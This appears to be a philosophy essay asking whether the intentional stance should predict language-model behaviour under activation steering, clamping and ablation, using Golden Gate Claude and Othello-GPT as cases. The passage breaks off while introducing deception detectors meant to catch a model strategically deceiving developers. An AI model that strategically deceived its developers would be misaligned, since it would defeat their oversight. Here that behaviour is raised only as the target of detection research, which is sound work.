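# Are predictions under internal intervention a fair test of the intentional stance?

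## The intentional stance and the interventions it is asked to predict

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and expecting it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the strategy in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his main example. He thought people already use it with one another and with animals, so it is closely related to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and related states.

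Researchers can now test the intentional stance in a way that a computer's chess opponent never could. They can overwrite part of the internal activity of a large language model (a program that has learned from large quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives) while it runs. Such an internal intervention changes a system's internal states directly, not through its inputs. The model's behaviour changes too, sometimes very strangely, and someone who knows only what the model believes and wants may well fail to predict the change. It is disputed whether this counts against the intentional stance. On a common view, people can't use folk psychology to predict the effects of brain lesions either, and few think less of it for that.

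### Predicting from beliefs and desires

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict an object's behavior from the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the predictor predicts that the object will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do in its situation.

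Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have. The predictor first assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. To attribute a false belief, the predictor must explain how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he believes, correctly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive him. For desires, the predictor starts with the basic ones (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds a desire for whatever the agent believes is the best means to them. The predictor also starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises that assumption downward as circumstances require. The result is a belief-desire attribution, a particular statement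 of what a system believes and wants, which the predictor uses to predict or explain what the system does.

In Dennett's everyday example, an observer in Mrs Gardner's kitchen hears her side of a telephone call. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up some wine on the way. The observer assumes that the caller is rational, now believes that the household needs wine, and wants the evening to go well. The observer therefore predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian physicist who makes the same prediction by calculating the motions of matter, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away and so avoids a collision. The observer can make the prediction without knowing about the intersection.

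Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. Dennett concedes that the strategy will not predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may well predict that he will side with the unions against his party. In chess, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. A language model's behaviour consists almost entirely of words, so a fair critic asks whether the predictor foresaw the kind of answer the model gave, not its exact wording.

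Dennett distinguishes the intentional stance from two other strategies. Someone taking the design stance predicts a system's behavior from what its parts are meant to do, assuming they do it. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Someone taking the physical stance predicts behavior from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. For the chess computer, the design stance means following the program's instructions, and the physical stance means tracing energy through the machine until it prints a move. An opponent who can do neither predicts the computer's move by asking what the best move would be. Dennett also held that only the physical stance can be used to predict malfunction, and one side of the present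 dispute relies heavily on this claim.

The rival method is a mechanistic account, which describes a model's internal components and how they produce its output. It does not fit neatly into Dennett's scheme. It is closest to the design stance applied at a low level, since it divides the model into parts and assigns each a function, but training produced those parts without an engineer planning them.

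Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. On this view, poor predictions bear on whether a system has beliefs at all, and on which beliefs it has. Even a few failures in odd cases could therefore matter, so we need to know which predictions should count.

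### Steering, clamping and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's internal activity for each token is a long list of numbers. We can picture this list as an arrow, or vector, h, in a space with one dimension for each number. In models such as Claude, the main list is a running total to which each layer adds its output.

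Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) begin *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, with the hypothesis that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the model's activity. They say the theory behind it is useful in practice but has had little testing. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that responds to a recognisable topic or property.

The three standard interventions use only h and one chosen direction d. Suppose h has just two entries, h = (2, 1), and d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of d already in h is a = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

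Activation steering adds the chosen direction, times a chosen strength, to the activity:

h′ = h + m·d

The multiplier m is the steering strength. With m = 5, the new state is (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and the amount of d rises from 2 to 7.

Feature clamping holds a feature at a fixed value c whatever the input:

h′ = h + (c − a)·d

With c = 10, the experimenter has to add 8·d = (4.8, 6.4), which gives (6.8, 7.4).

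Ablation removes the part of h that lies along d:

h′ = h − a·d

Here that means (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This is the same as clamping at zero, though some experimenters use an average value instead of zero.

The difference between the methods shows up when the input changes. Suppose another text puts the model in the state (1, −2), for which a = −1.

| Intervention | From (2, 1) | Amount of d | From (1, −2) | Amount of d |
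|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Steering, m = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Clamping, c = 10 | (6.8, 7.4) | 10 | (7.6, 6.8) | 10 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Steering moves both states by the same amount, so a difference of 3 along d remains a difference of 3. Clamping and ablation remove that difference, so the activity along d at that layer no longer depends on what the user wrote. All three operations leave the activity at right angles to d unchanged, which is why a clamped model can still read the question and answer in grammatical English.

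In practice, choosing d is hard. A common steering method subtracts the average activity on examples that lack the concept from the average on examples that contain it. Templeton and colleagues tried a version of this with only a few examples, on seven concepts for which they already had a working feature. The resulting directions steered the model about as well as the features for two concepts and were useless for the other five. They warn that the directions might do better with more examples.

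Ablation is mostly a way to find out which parts of the activity matter for a given output. The same researchers gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set the model's active features to zero one at a time. The features that did most to favour "Sacramento" over "Albany" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

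### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model with one feature turned up, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nobody had gone into the model looking for a bridge. Templeton and colleagues recorded Sonnet's activity halfway through its layers and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each recorded state as a sum of ingredients:

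ĥ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·dₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the amount of it present (never below zero), and b is a constant. Training minimised the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, and the penalty forces most of them to zero. The largest of three such networks had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt states accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activity at that layer, so they may have missed a good deal of it.

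To find features among so many, the researchers entered a phrase and checked which features activated most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest response came from feature number 31,164,353. The next strongest came from separate features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The top feature's strongest activations in ordinary text were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

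To clamp the bridge feature, the researchers split the state at every token into the rebuilt part and the leftover error. They replaced the feature's f with a fixed value c, left the error alone, and ran the remaining layers on the result. This gives h′ = h + (c − f)·d, the clamping formula above with the autoencoder's f in place of a. The values of f and a can differ because the directions of different features overlap. (In the toy example, if f were 1.5 where a is 2, setting the feature to zero would leave (1.1, −0.2), which still contains 0.5 of d.) When a user writes about something unrelated to the bridge, f is normally zero, and the clamp amounts to steering with m = c.

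For the result that made the case famous, they set c to ten times the highest value the feature had reached in the autoencoder's training data. That is a large change, and fairly typical of the method. Interesting behaviour usually required values beyond the observed range, and they suspect this is because they changed one feature alone, when related features would ordinarily rise together. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model's output typically became incoherent, and it might repeat a single token indefinitely.

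With the feature clamped to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, Sonnet usually answered a question about its physical form with something like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model", but the clamped model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and added that its physical form was the bridge itself. It brought up the bridge in answer to almost any query, even when it wasn't relevant.

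The public version, which Anthropic named Golden Gate Claude, behaved in the same way. When a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would likely say that it looked like the bridge. Anthropic kept the demonstration online for 24 hours. The figure of ten applies only to the experiment in the paper, as Anthropic did not state a strength in its notice for the public version.

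Anthropic stressed that it had not produced the effect through a hidden instruction to play a bridge or through further training. The case is useful to philosophers because no one had asked Golden Gate Claude to play a bridge. When someone does ask, the intentional stance is easy to apply, since the model knows what the user wants and obliges.

### Failure or mismatch?

Under Dennett's procedure, the ordinary Sonnet ought to believe that it is an AI model, because its training made that fact available, and ought to want to help the user, because that is its purpose. When a user asks about its physical form, it ought to deny having one, and it did. When a user asks how to spend ten dollars, it ought to suggest something that a person with ten dollars might like. It could suggest paying a bridge toll, but a predictor listing half a dozen likely suggestions would be unlikely to include that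 one.

Clamping the feature changes nothing that the procedure starts from. The user types the same question to a model with the same training and purpose, and Dennett's rule assigns beliefs according to what experience has made available. A predictor who follows the rule therefore makes the same forecast with or without the clamp. But the unclamped model denies having a body, while the clamped model claims to be a bridge, so the forecast gets the substance of the clamped model's answer wrong. It also seems unlikely that conversation could have brought Sonnet to the same state, since nothing in the autoencoder's training data had pushed the feature to even a fifth of the clamped value.

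One can object that nobody told the predictor about the clamp. A predictor who knew of it might attribute to the model a fixation on the bridge, or the belief that it is the bridge, and predict its behavior on that basis. The experimenters themselves described models this way. Anthropic called the model "effectively obsessed with the bridge". Templeton and colleagues, reporting a different experiment, wrote that the model was "tricked" into believing that its task was an addition. They had shown Sonnet a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped a feature for addition at five times its maximum. Sonnet gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. In this case the attribution helps predict the behavior, because a system that believes the function adds should answer 3 and explain its answer that way.

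The bridge case is messier, because no simple attribution fits all of the model's answers. If the model believed it was the bridge, that would explain its account of its physical form and perhaps its advice about the toll, but not why the hero of its love story is a car. If it merely wanted to talk about the bridge, that would explain the story and the toll advice, but not its claim to be the bridge.

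It also matters whether beliefs are attributed before or after the behaviour is known. Dennett points out that one could credit a lectern with the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The prediction that it will not move is always correct but worthless, because everybody already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit. Someone who diagnoses an obsession with bridges after reading the transcripts can explain them just as easily. The diagnosis could still help predict the answer to the next question, as it would with a human eccentric. The mechanistic explanation faces the same demand, since it is a separate question whether anyone used the feature's label to predict the bridge answers in advance.

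So the forecast for the ordinary model was wrong about the clamped one. That may be a failure of the intentional stance, or it may only show that the clamped model lies outside its scope, the range of circumstances about which a theory claims to make predictions. Philosophers can take one of three positions:

- Interventions lie outside the scope of the stance, which concerns what a working agent does in the light of what it perceives and learns, so a wrong forecast about an agent whose insides someone has overwritten costs the stance nothing.
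- The stance must answer for interventions, because a belief-desire attribution that picks out what really produces the behaviour ought to support predictions about what happens when someone changes the producer.
- It depends on the intervention: a content-directed intervention, an internal change that can be described as altering a particular belief or desire, is a fair test, and a change with no such description is not.

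## The case that interventions lie outside what the stance claims

Someone can admit that the forecast for Golden Gate Claude was wrong and still deny that the intentional stance was at fault. On this view, every such forecast applies only if the system is running normally, and Golden Gate Claude was not, because the experimenters had altered it before it wrote anything. The philosophers whose arguments support this view were writing about people and chess computers, so each argument needs some adapting before it applies to a clamped model.

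### Dennett on breakdowns

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett says that an opponent who predicts a chess computer's move by looking for its best one assumes that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal. If either assumption is false, the prediction may fail. He calls such predictions "very precarious" and adds that they are open to "short-circuit falsifications that are in principle unpredictable from this stance". That phrase comes close to exempting internal interventions from what the stance claims to predict. He connects it mainly with lapses and weaknesses in the design, but a breakdown also undermines the prediction because it violates the first assumption.

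Dennett advises changing stance when a machine breaks down. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. In *True Believers*, he says to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock will do after somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium. People also tire and malfunction, and he thinks this can put them in conditions that the intentional strategy can't describe, much as nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

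The researchers who clamped the bridge feature were in the redesigner's position, so on Dennett's scheme they were not entitled to predict the result by asking what a rational assistant would say. His remarks also help explain why it is hard to find a belief that fits all of the clamped model's answers. Even in mild cases, such as a person who seems to be deceiving himself, he thinks the rules for attributing beliefs yield no stable answer, and that there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. There may likewise be no fact about whether the clamped Sonnet believed it was a bridge.

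"Malfunction" is a poor word for this case, though, because nothing in the model broke. The layers after the clamp processed the altered state as training had shaped them to process any state. Dennett also makes an exception for a machine designed to fail after a certain time, because failing is part of that machine's proper functioning. Anthropic set up the public version of Golden Gate Claude to be obsessed with the bridge, and it behaved as intended. A user who had read the announcement could predict from the design stance, without any physics, that the next answer would mention the bridge. So a defender of the exemption does better to say that the stance covers Sonnet as training left it, and to leave open whether the altered model is broken.

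Elsewhere, *Intentional Systems* gives a better argument for the exemption. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would expect the same of any Martians he could talk to, because the prediction depends only on their being able to get the answer right and wanting to. It doesn't depend on any particular account of how the mathematicians work inside, so he concludes that its success can't confirm or disconfirm any such account.

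By the same reasoning, the result of the clamp does not count against the stance. The prediction that Sonnet will deny having a body is based on what a rational assistant would say, and it would be the same for an assistant with an entirely different architecture. It contains no information about the bridge feature, so it implies nothing about what happens when someone turns that feature up.

### Other things being equal

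Dennett's assumption of normal functioning has a counterpart in the generalisations of folk psychology. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, open with one of these. It is a schema, a sentence with blanks for a goal p and a kind of action K, and it applies to a person who meets five conditions:

- The person desires that p.
- No other desire overrides this one.
- The person believes that an action of kind K will bring p about.
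- The person believes that such an action is within their power.
- The person does not believe that some other kind of action is both within their power and a preferable way to bring p about.

Then, *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal), "the desire and the beliefs will cause him to perform an action" of kind K.

In the example of the user with ten dollars to spend, p is that the user gets a useful suggestion, and K is suggesting something that a person with ten dollars might like. By Dennett's rules, Sonnet meets all five conditions whether or not it is clamped, because the clamp changes nothing that the rules start from. Yet the clamped model recommends paying a bridge toll. Horgan and Woodward characterise beliefs and desires mainly by their causal relations to each other, to perception and other stimuli, and to behaviour. The clamp is not a stimulus, a belief or a desire. It acts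 from outside on the process by which the desire and beliefs should produce the answer, so the final clause, that other things are equal, is not met.

One could instead say that the clamp breaks one of the five listed conditions, perhaps by giving Sonnet an overriding desire to talk about the bridge. That would not refute the schema either, since it covers only agents who meet the conditions. But anyone who knew about the new desire could use folk psychology to predict what the model would do, so the intervention would fall within the stance. Someone who wants interventions to fall outside it has to argue that the clamp violates the *ceteris paribus* clause instead.

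How much the clause excuses depends on its wording. Churchland (1981) states similar laws with more specific hedges in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q, "barring confusion, distraction, etc." His law about action is that someone who wants p, believes that q would bring it about, and is able to bring about q will do so, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies. Read strictly, this law exempts a clamped Sonnet only if the clamp took away its ability to suggest anything better.

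Churchland compares these laws with one from physics, on which a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, and he thinks their structures are perfectly parallel. But if somebody gives the body an extra push, the physicist can add it to f and calculate the new acceleration. Folk psychology is at a disadvantage here because it has no quantity to which anyone could add a clamped feature, so someone can use the clause to excuse a failed prediction but not to correct it.

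### Churchland's list and the reply to it

Churchland draws the comparison with physics to show that folk psychology is a theory and, like other theories, could be false. He grants that it explains and predicts a good deal of behaviour, but lists phenomena it leaves largely or wholly mysterious: mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, the ability to catch a fly ball on the run, how we construct a three-dimensional image from the patterns on two retinas, perceptual illusions, the speed of memory, and learning, especially in infants and animals without language. He thinks these gaps show that folk psychology is superficial at best and that there is a real possibility it is false, though he doesn't claim they refute it.

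Horgan and Woodward reply that some of the items are less mysterious than Churchland suggests, because psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning from concepts much like belief and desire. Their main objection is that Churchland assumes he can tell in advance which phenomena a successful psychology must explain, and which it must explain together. They think the history of science gives little reason to trust such judgments. People often required early theories of optics to account for facts that we now assign to the physiology or psychology of vision, and this hindered optics. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny and ductile by the same factors that explained how metals form compounds. Lavoisier's theory dealt only with compounds, and critics at first held that against it. Folk psychology may likewise be a good theory of ordinary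 actions even if it doesn't explain sleep or how we catch a ball.

A reader may strongly doubt that folk psychology has to explain sleep, and Horgan and Woodward are surely right at least that it doesn't.

The reply works less well for Golden Gate Claude. Folk psychology makes no prediction about what sleep is for, whereas the prediction about Sonnet was definite and wrong. That prediction was also about how a speaker would answer a plain question, which is as central to folk psychology as compounds were to Lavoisier's chemistry. The bridge case is unusual because of the speaker's condition. A theory's scope can exclude kinds of behaviour or conditions, and the examples from optics and chemistry are relevant only to the kinds. Mental illness is the item on Churchland's list most like a clamped feature, since it involves people talking and acting under unusual conditions. When Horgan and Woodward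 name what folk psychology needn't explain, they mention visual perception, sleep and complicated muscular coordination, but not mental illness.

They hold that judging what a theory ought to cover takes considerable theoretical knowledge, and that our knowledge of many psychological phenomena is still primitive. If so, their objection to Churchland, who simply asserts that folk psychology should cover sleep, also applies to anyone who simply asserts that interventions fall outside it.

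### Interventions that bypass reasons

Work on causation gives a reason to treat interventions as special. On interventionist accounts, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses a barometer to explain what makes an intervention suitable. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. If someone changes the reading by changing the pressure, the chance of a storm changes too, though barometers don't cause storms. To find out whether the reading itself matters, an experimenter has to control it completely, for instance by setting it with a randomising device, so that the pressure no longer affects it. Woodward describes this as breaking the causal arrows leading into the variable, and philosophers call such an intervention surgical.

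Campbell (2007), in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, tries to extend the interventionist account of causation to psychology and considers, among other problems, how reasons can be causes. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, says Campbell thinks the account needs amending because of what the surgical condition requires when the variable is a psychological state.

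Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* gives the example of Jim, who goes to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes there is some there. Suppose he believes this because he saw a full pot. An intervention that breaks every causal arrow into the belief cuts it off from that reason and from any other. Jim would go on believing there was coffee even while he looked at an empty pot, and nothing he noticed or worked out could change his mind. A predictor who expects Jim to revise his belief when the evidence changes is relying on the connection that the experimenter has cut.

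Campbell concludes only that the interventionist account of causation has to change before it fits psychology. Exempting the stance takes a further step, but a short one, because Dennett's first rule ties beliefs to experience, and a belief under surgical control no longer depends on experience. Campbell's later book may also support the exemption. According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, he holds that we have access to the causal processes in other people's minds through imaginative understanding, as when we follow the train of thought that led Billy to accept a job offer. It is hard to imagine a train of thought that leads an assistant from a question about its physical form to the conclusion that it is the Golden Gate Bridge.

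Clamping is surgical in Woodward's sense, but steering isn't because the text keeps some influence over the feature. Eronen (2018), in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, expects most interventions in psychology to be "fat-handed and soft", meaning that they disturb other variables along with the target and leave the target's usual causes in place. At the strength used for the bridge, clamping and steering differ little. If the researchers had added ten times the feature's observed maximum instead of fixing it there, ordinary text could have moved the total only between ten and eleven times that maximum. If they had added much less, the text would still have had considerable influence over the feature, and Campbell's argument would be a weaker defence of the stance.

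The argument does not apply when an experimenter changes a belief by supplying evidence. Eronen describes experiments in which people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told that the hat was red. They then report a red hat when the experimenters ask about the event. Someone using the stance should predict this, because the subjects had a reason to believe the hat was red. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, draw a similar distinction between misbeliefs that arise while belief formation is working normally, for instance from inaccurate information, and misbeliefs that result from its breakdown, such as delusions.

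The exemption needs a sharper line between interventions and ordinary causes of belief than there is. In *True Believers* Dennett allows that a false belief can start in a hallucination. If a man in a bar hallucinates a snake on a stool and believes it is there, anyone can predict that he will back away, even though he had no reason to hallucinate. A defender of the exemption can answer that the man reasons normally once he has the belief, while the clamp acted on Sonnet at every token, including while it composed its answer. That seems right about the bridge case, but it also suggests that the exemption should depend on how much of the later reasoning an intervention leaves intact, which a blanket exemption ignores.

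### Stating the exemption in advance

A theory can't be refuted if its defenders explain away every failure, and the intentional stance already gives its users many ways to do that. Dennett observes that when a person does something unexpected, we first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or has different priorities, and only later question his rationality. If none of that helps, we switch to another stance. If failed predictions under intervention are also exempt, it becomes hard to say what would count as a failure.

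Critics of belief-desire psychology have long had a similar suspicion. Dennett reports that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner suspected its claims of being empty because they fit the data too easily, like the explanation of Molière's doctor that a sleeping powder works by its power to cause sleep. Churchland suggests that folk psychology may owe its success to selective application and forced interpretation. He describes its history as a retreat, in which people once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury but now explain only the higher animals this way. An unsympathetic reader would see exempting interventions as a further retreat. The charge would be unanswerable if "running in its ordinary way" meant only "behaving rationally", because the stance's claim would then be true whatever agents did.

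The defender can reply that a limit on scope is legitimate if it comes before the results. Dennett's bet on the mathematicians is a small example. He allows in advance for a few who mishear, a few who are obstreperous and a few who make slips of the tongue, and he still commits himself to more than nine hundred correct answers in a thousand. If only six hundred said thirty-five, he couldn't put the rest down to mishearing. A comparable statement for Sonnet, with an invented figure, might read:

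> These forecasts apply only to conversations in which the model's activity results solely from its trained weights and the text it has received, and no one sets, adds to or removes activity while it runs. In 1,000 such conversations in which a user sincerely asks about the model's physical form, the model will deny having a body at least 900 times.

A person could use this rule to sort conversations from a log of the experimenters' settings, without reading any answers. The forecast can also fail. If an unclamped Sonnet told 200 of the 1,000 users that it was a bridge, the forecast's defenders could not use the rule to excuse the error.

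The rule covers only changes made while the model runs, because training also bypassed reasons when it altered Sonnet's weights. A rule against everything that bypasses reasons would therefore exclude the whole model, including the wish to help that the predictor relies on.

A defender could adopt a narrower rule, such as excluding only interventions that push a feature beyond its highest observed value. That would still excuse the failure over the bridge, but failed predictions under gentler clamps would count against the stance. A rule excluding all interventions is simpler to check, but the narrower rule fits the arguments better, since a clamp within the normal range may leave most of the model's reasoning as it was.

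Whichever rule a defender adopts, it has to exclude successes as well as failures. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the addition feature in Sonnet, attributing a false belief to the model helped to predict its behaviour. But the clamp went beyond the feature's observed range, so both rules exclude the case, and the defender can't count it in the stance's favour. Anyone who does count it has to let failures under similar interventions count against the stance.

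## The case that the stance must answer for interventions

The obvious explanation of Sonnet's mistake under the addition clamp is that it answered 3 because it believed the program adds. "Because" normally introduces a cause, and if the belief caused the answer, removing the belief should have changed the answer. The explanation therefore implies a claim about an intervention, so a philosopher who thinks beliefs cause behaviour can't easily excuse the intentional stance from every prediction about interventions.

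### From causes to interventions

In full, the argument has five steps:

1. People offer belief-desire attributions as causal explanations. Someone who says that Jim went to the kitchen because he believed there was coffee there means that the belief helped to cause the trip.
2. To say that X causes Y is to say that some intervention on X would change Y.
3. So whoever says that a belief caused an act must accept that some intervention on that belief would change the act.
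4. Researchers can intervene on the internal states of a language model, and some of their interventions may change what it believes.
5. So whoever explains the model's behaviour by its beliefs owes some predictions about internal interventions, and if those predictions fail, the explanation suffers.

The second step is the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward develops at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, a causal claim can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention. The moon causes the tides, though nobody can move the moon. For most of history, nobody could test claims about intervening directly on a belief either. Such claims are more testable now that experimenters can overwrite a model's activity, at least where they can find the right activity.

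Woodward had defended the first step with Horgan eighteen years earlier. They think that the concept of a person is the concept of a creature whose beliefs and desires systematically cause its behaviour. They therefore reject Dennett's view that beliefs and desires are "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action, like the components in a parallelogram of forces. That view seemed to protect folk psychology, because it makes beliefs compatible with virtually anything that neuroscientists might discover. Horgan and Woodward object that a fiction can help someone predict an action but can't cause one, and so can't explain why the person acted. They concede that, on their causal reading, folk psychology would fail if the correct psychology turned out to be a radical form of behaviourism.

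The argument is limited because its second step is only that *some* intervention on X would change Y. Horgan and Woodward compare the user of folk psychology to someone who judges that lack of water caused a camel to die. That person needn't know any physiology, but does have to accept that the camel would probably have lived if someone had given it water. They don't have to say what would have happened if someone had pumped water into its lungs. Similarly, the failed forecast for Golden Gate Claude counts against a causal explanation of Sonnet's answers only if the clamp changed a belief or desire that the explanation mentions, and which internal changes do that is also disputed. So the argument shows that interventions can't all be exempted, but not that the bridge clamp was a fair test.

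### Churchland on damaged brains

In *Matter and Consciousness*, Churchland (1999) attacks folk psychology on similar grounds without relying on any theory of causation. He accuses it of "explanatory, predictive, and manipulative" failures, and the manipulative failures are the most relevant here. People who know the causes of something can often change it, but he points out that folk psychology has not taught us how to cure mental illness.

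He concedes that its poverty may not be obvious if we consider only normal brains. But when we turn to people with damaged brains and their many puzzling deficits, he says, our descriptive and explanatory resources "start to claw the air". He compares this to how Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light, and how the classical gas law fails at high pressures and temperatures.

A defender may well be happy with the comparison to Newton's mechanics, since engineers still use it to design bridges. But physicists can calculate how large its errors are. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a momentum about half a per cent too low, and at nine tenths it gives less than half the true figure. Nobody has a similar formula for how far an experimenter can push a feature before forecasts from beliefs and desires become unreliable. Experimenters could measure this by raising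 the steering strength in small steps and recording how often the forecasts fail.

Churchland also argues, more strongly, that folk psychology misdescribes normal brains too, just as Newton's laws were never exactly true of slow bodies, only very close. Physicists learned this partly from fast bodies. I doubt the comparison supports so much. Newton's laws are supposed to hold for all bodies, whereas much of folk psychology describes which states lead to which others in a working mind. That description could be accurate and still fail once the mind's organisation is disrupted.

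Smaller changes can still show that a map is wrong. If it shows that the only road into a town crosses a certain bridge, then closing that bridge should cut the town off, and if traffic still gets through, the map was wrong all along. A map's failure after an earthquake wouldn't show this, so the strength of Churchland's argument depends on how closely a given brain injury or clamp resembles closing a bridge.

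His examples of discarded theories include the belief, in earlier centuries, that psychosis was possession by Satan's spirit. That theory also explained behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. The patient's own beliefs and desires no longer made sense of the behaviour, so observers supplied a second agent whose beliefs and desires did. It would be easy to make the same mistake with Golden Gate Claude by supposing that something inside it loves the bridge.

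### Changing one belief at a time

Step 3 refers to an intervention on *that* belief, which assumes an experimenter could change one belief and leave the rest alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, doubt that some neural networks contain anything an experimenter could single out this way.

They argue that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and its own causal role. In their example, Alice wants to read her e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes that she can do either by going to her office. She goes. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether she went for the e-mail, for the assistant or for both. An interventionist would say how to find out: remove the belief about the e-mail, leave the other in place, and see whether she still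 goes. (If she does, the second belief may have been a cause all along or may have stepped in as a substitute, so one experiment might not settle it.)

Ramsey, Stich and Garon contrast this picture with a small network they trained to classify sixteen statements as true or false. The network stored what it had learned about all sixteen in the same set of connections, and they found no part that represented only one statement. They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs of the kind that folk psychology describes. Changing the connections in such a network to delete one belief would probably disturb others.

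Their conclusion is conditional and concerns what a network stores permanently. A model whose stored knowledge is thoroughly mixed together might still keep different pieces of information apart while it works on a particular input, which is when steering and clamping act on it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a case. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

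That result alone doesn't show that the model, Othello-GPT, uses a representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves. So the experimenters edited the model's internal activity to change the colour it indicated for a square. The model's moves changed as expected, sometimes to ones that were illegal on the actual board.

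Here someone taking the intentional stance could have predicted the effect of an internal intervention without knowing anything else about the network. A player who wants to make a legal move and now believes that a certain white square is black will pick a move that would be legal if it were black. This is good evidence that the attribution of a single belief can pass the test in step 5. But the case is very favourable, because a square has three possible states and the rules fix what follows from each. Nobody has such rules for Alice's belief about her e-mail. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb, and they leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

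Horgan and Woodward also borrow a way to keep beliefs as causes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On his view, every particular mental event is also an event in the brain, but no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Alice's belief about her e-mail could then cause her trip today even if the same belief took a different form in her brain next week. This protects folk psychology if researchers never find a neat location for each belief, but it also makes step 5 harder to apply. The researchers who clamped the bridge feature used one direction in every conversation. If the same belief can take a different form each time, a defender can always say that a failed edit missed the belief.

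### What developers need from an attribution

Most people who say that a chatbot "thinks" something have no plans to examine its internals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini is confused because it thinks his project uses one software tool when it uses another. He adds a line to the prompt and tries again. He needs nothing more from the attribution, and what happened inside the model makes no difference to him.

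The three Google DeepMind researchers follow Dennett in tying belief to predictability. They think an explicit internal representation of a belief might be enough for having it, but isn't necessary. Their subject, however, is the deception detector, a tool that examines a model's internals. It is meant to reveal when a model is strategically deceiving people, possibly without any behavioural evidence, and a developer might rely on it to decide whether to investigate a model, retrain it or pause its release.

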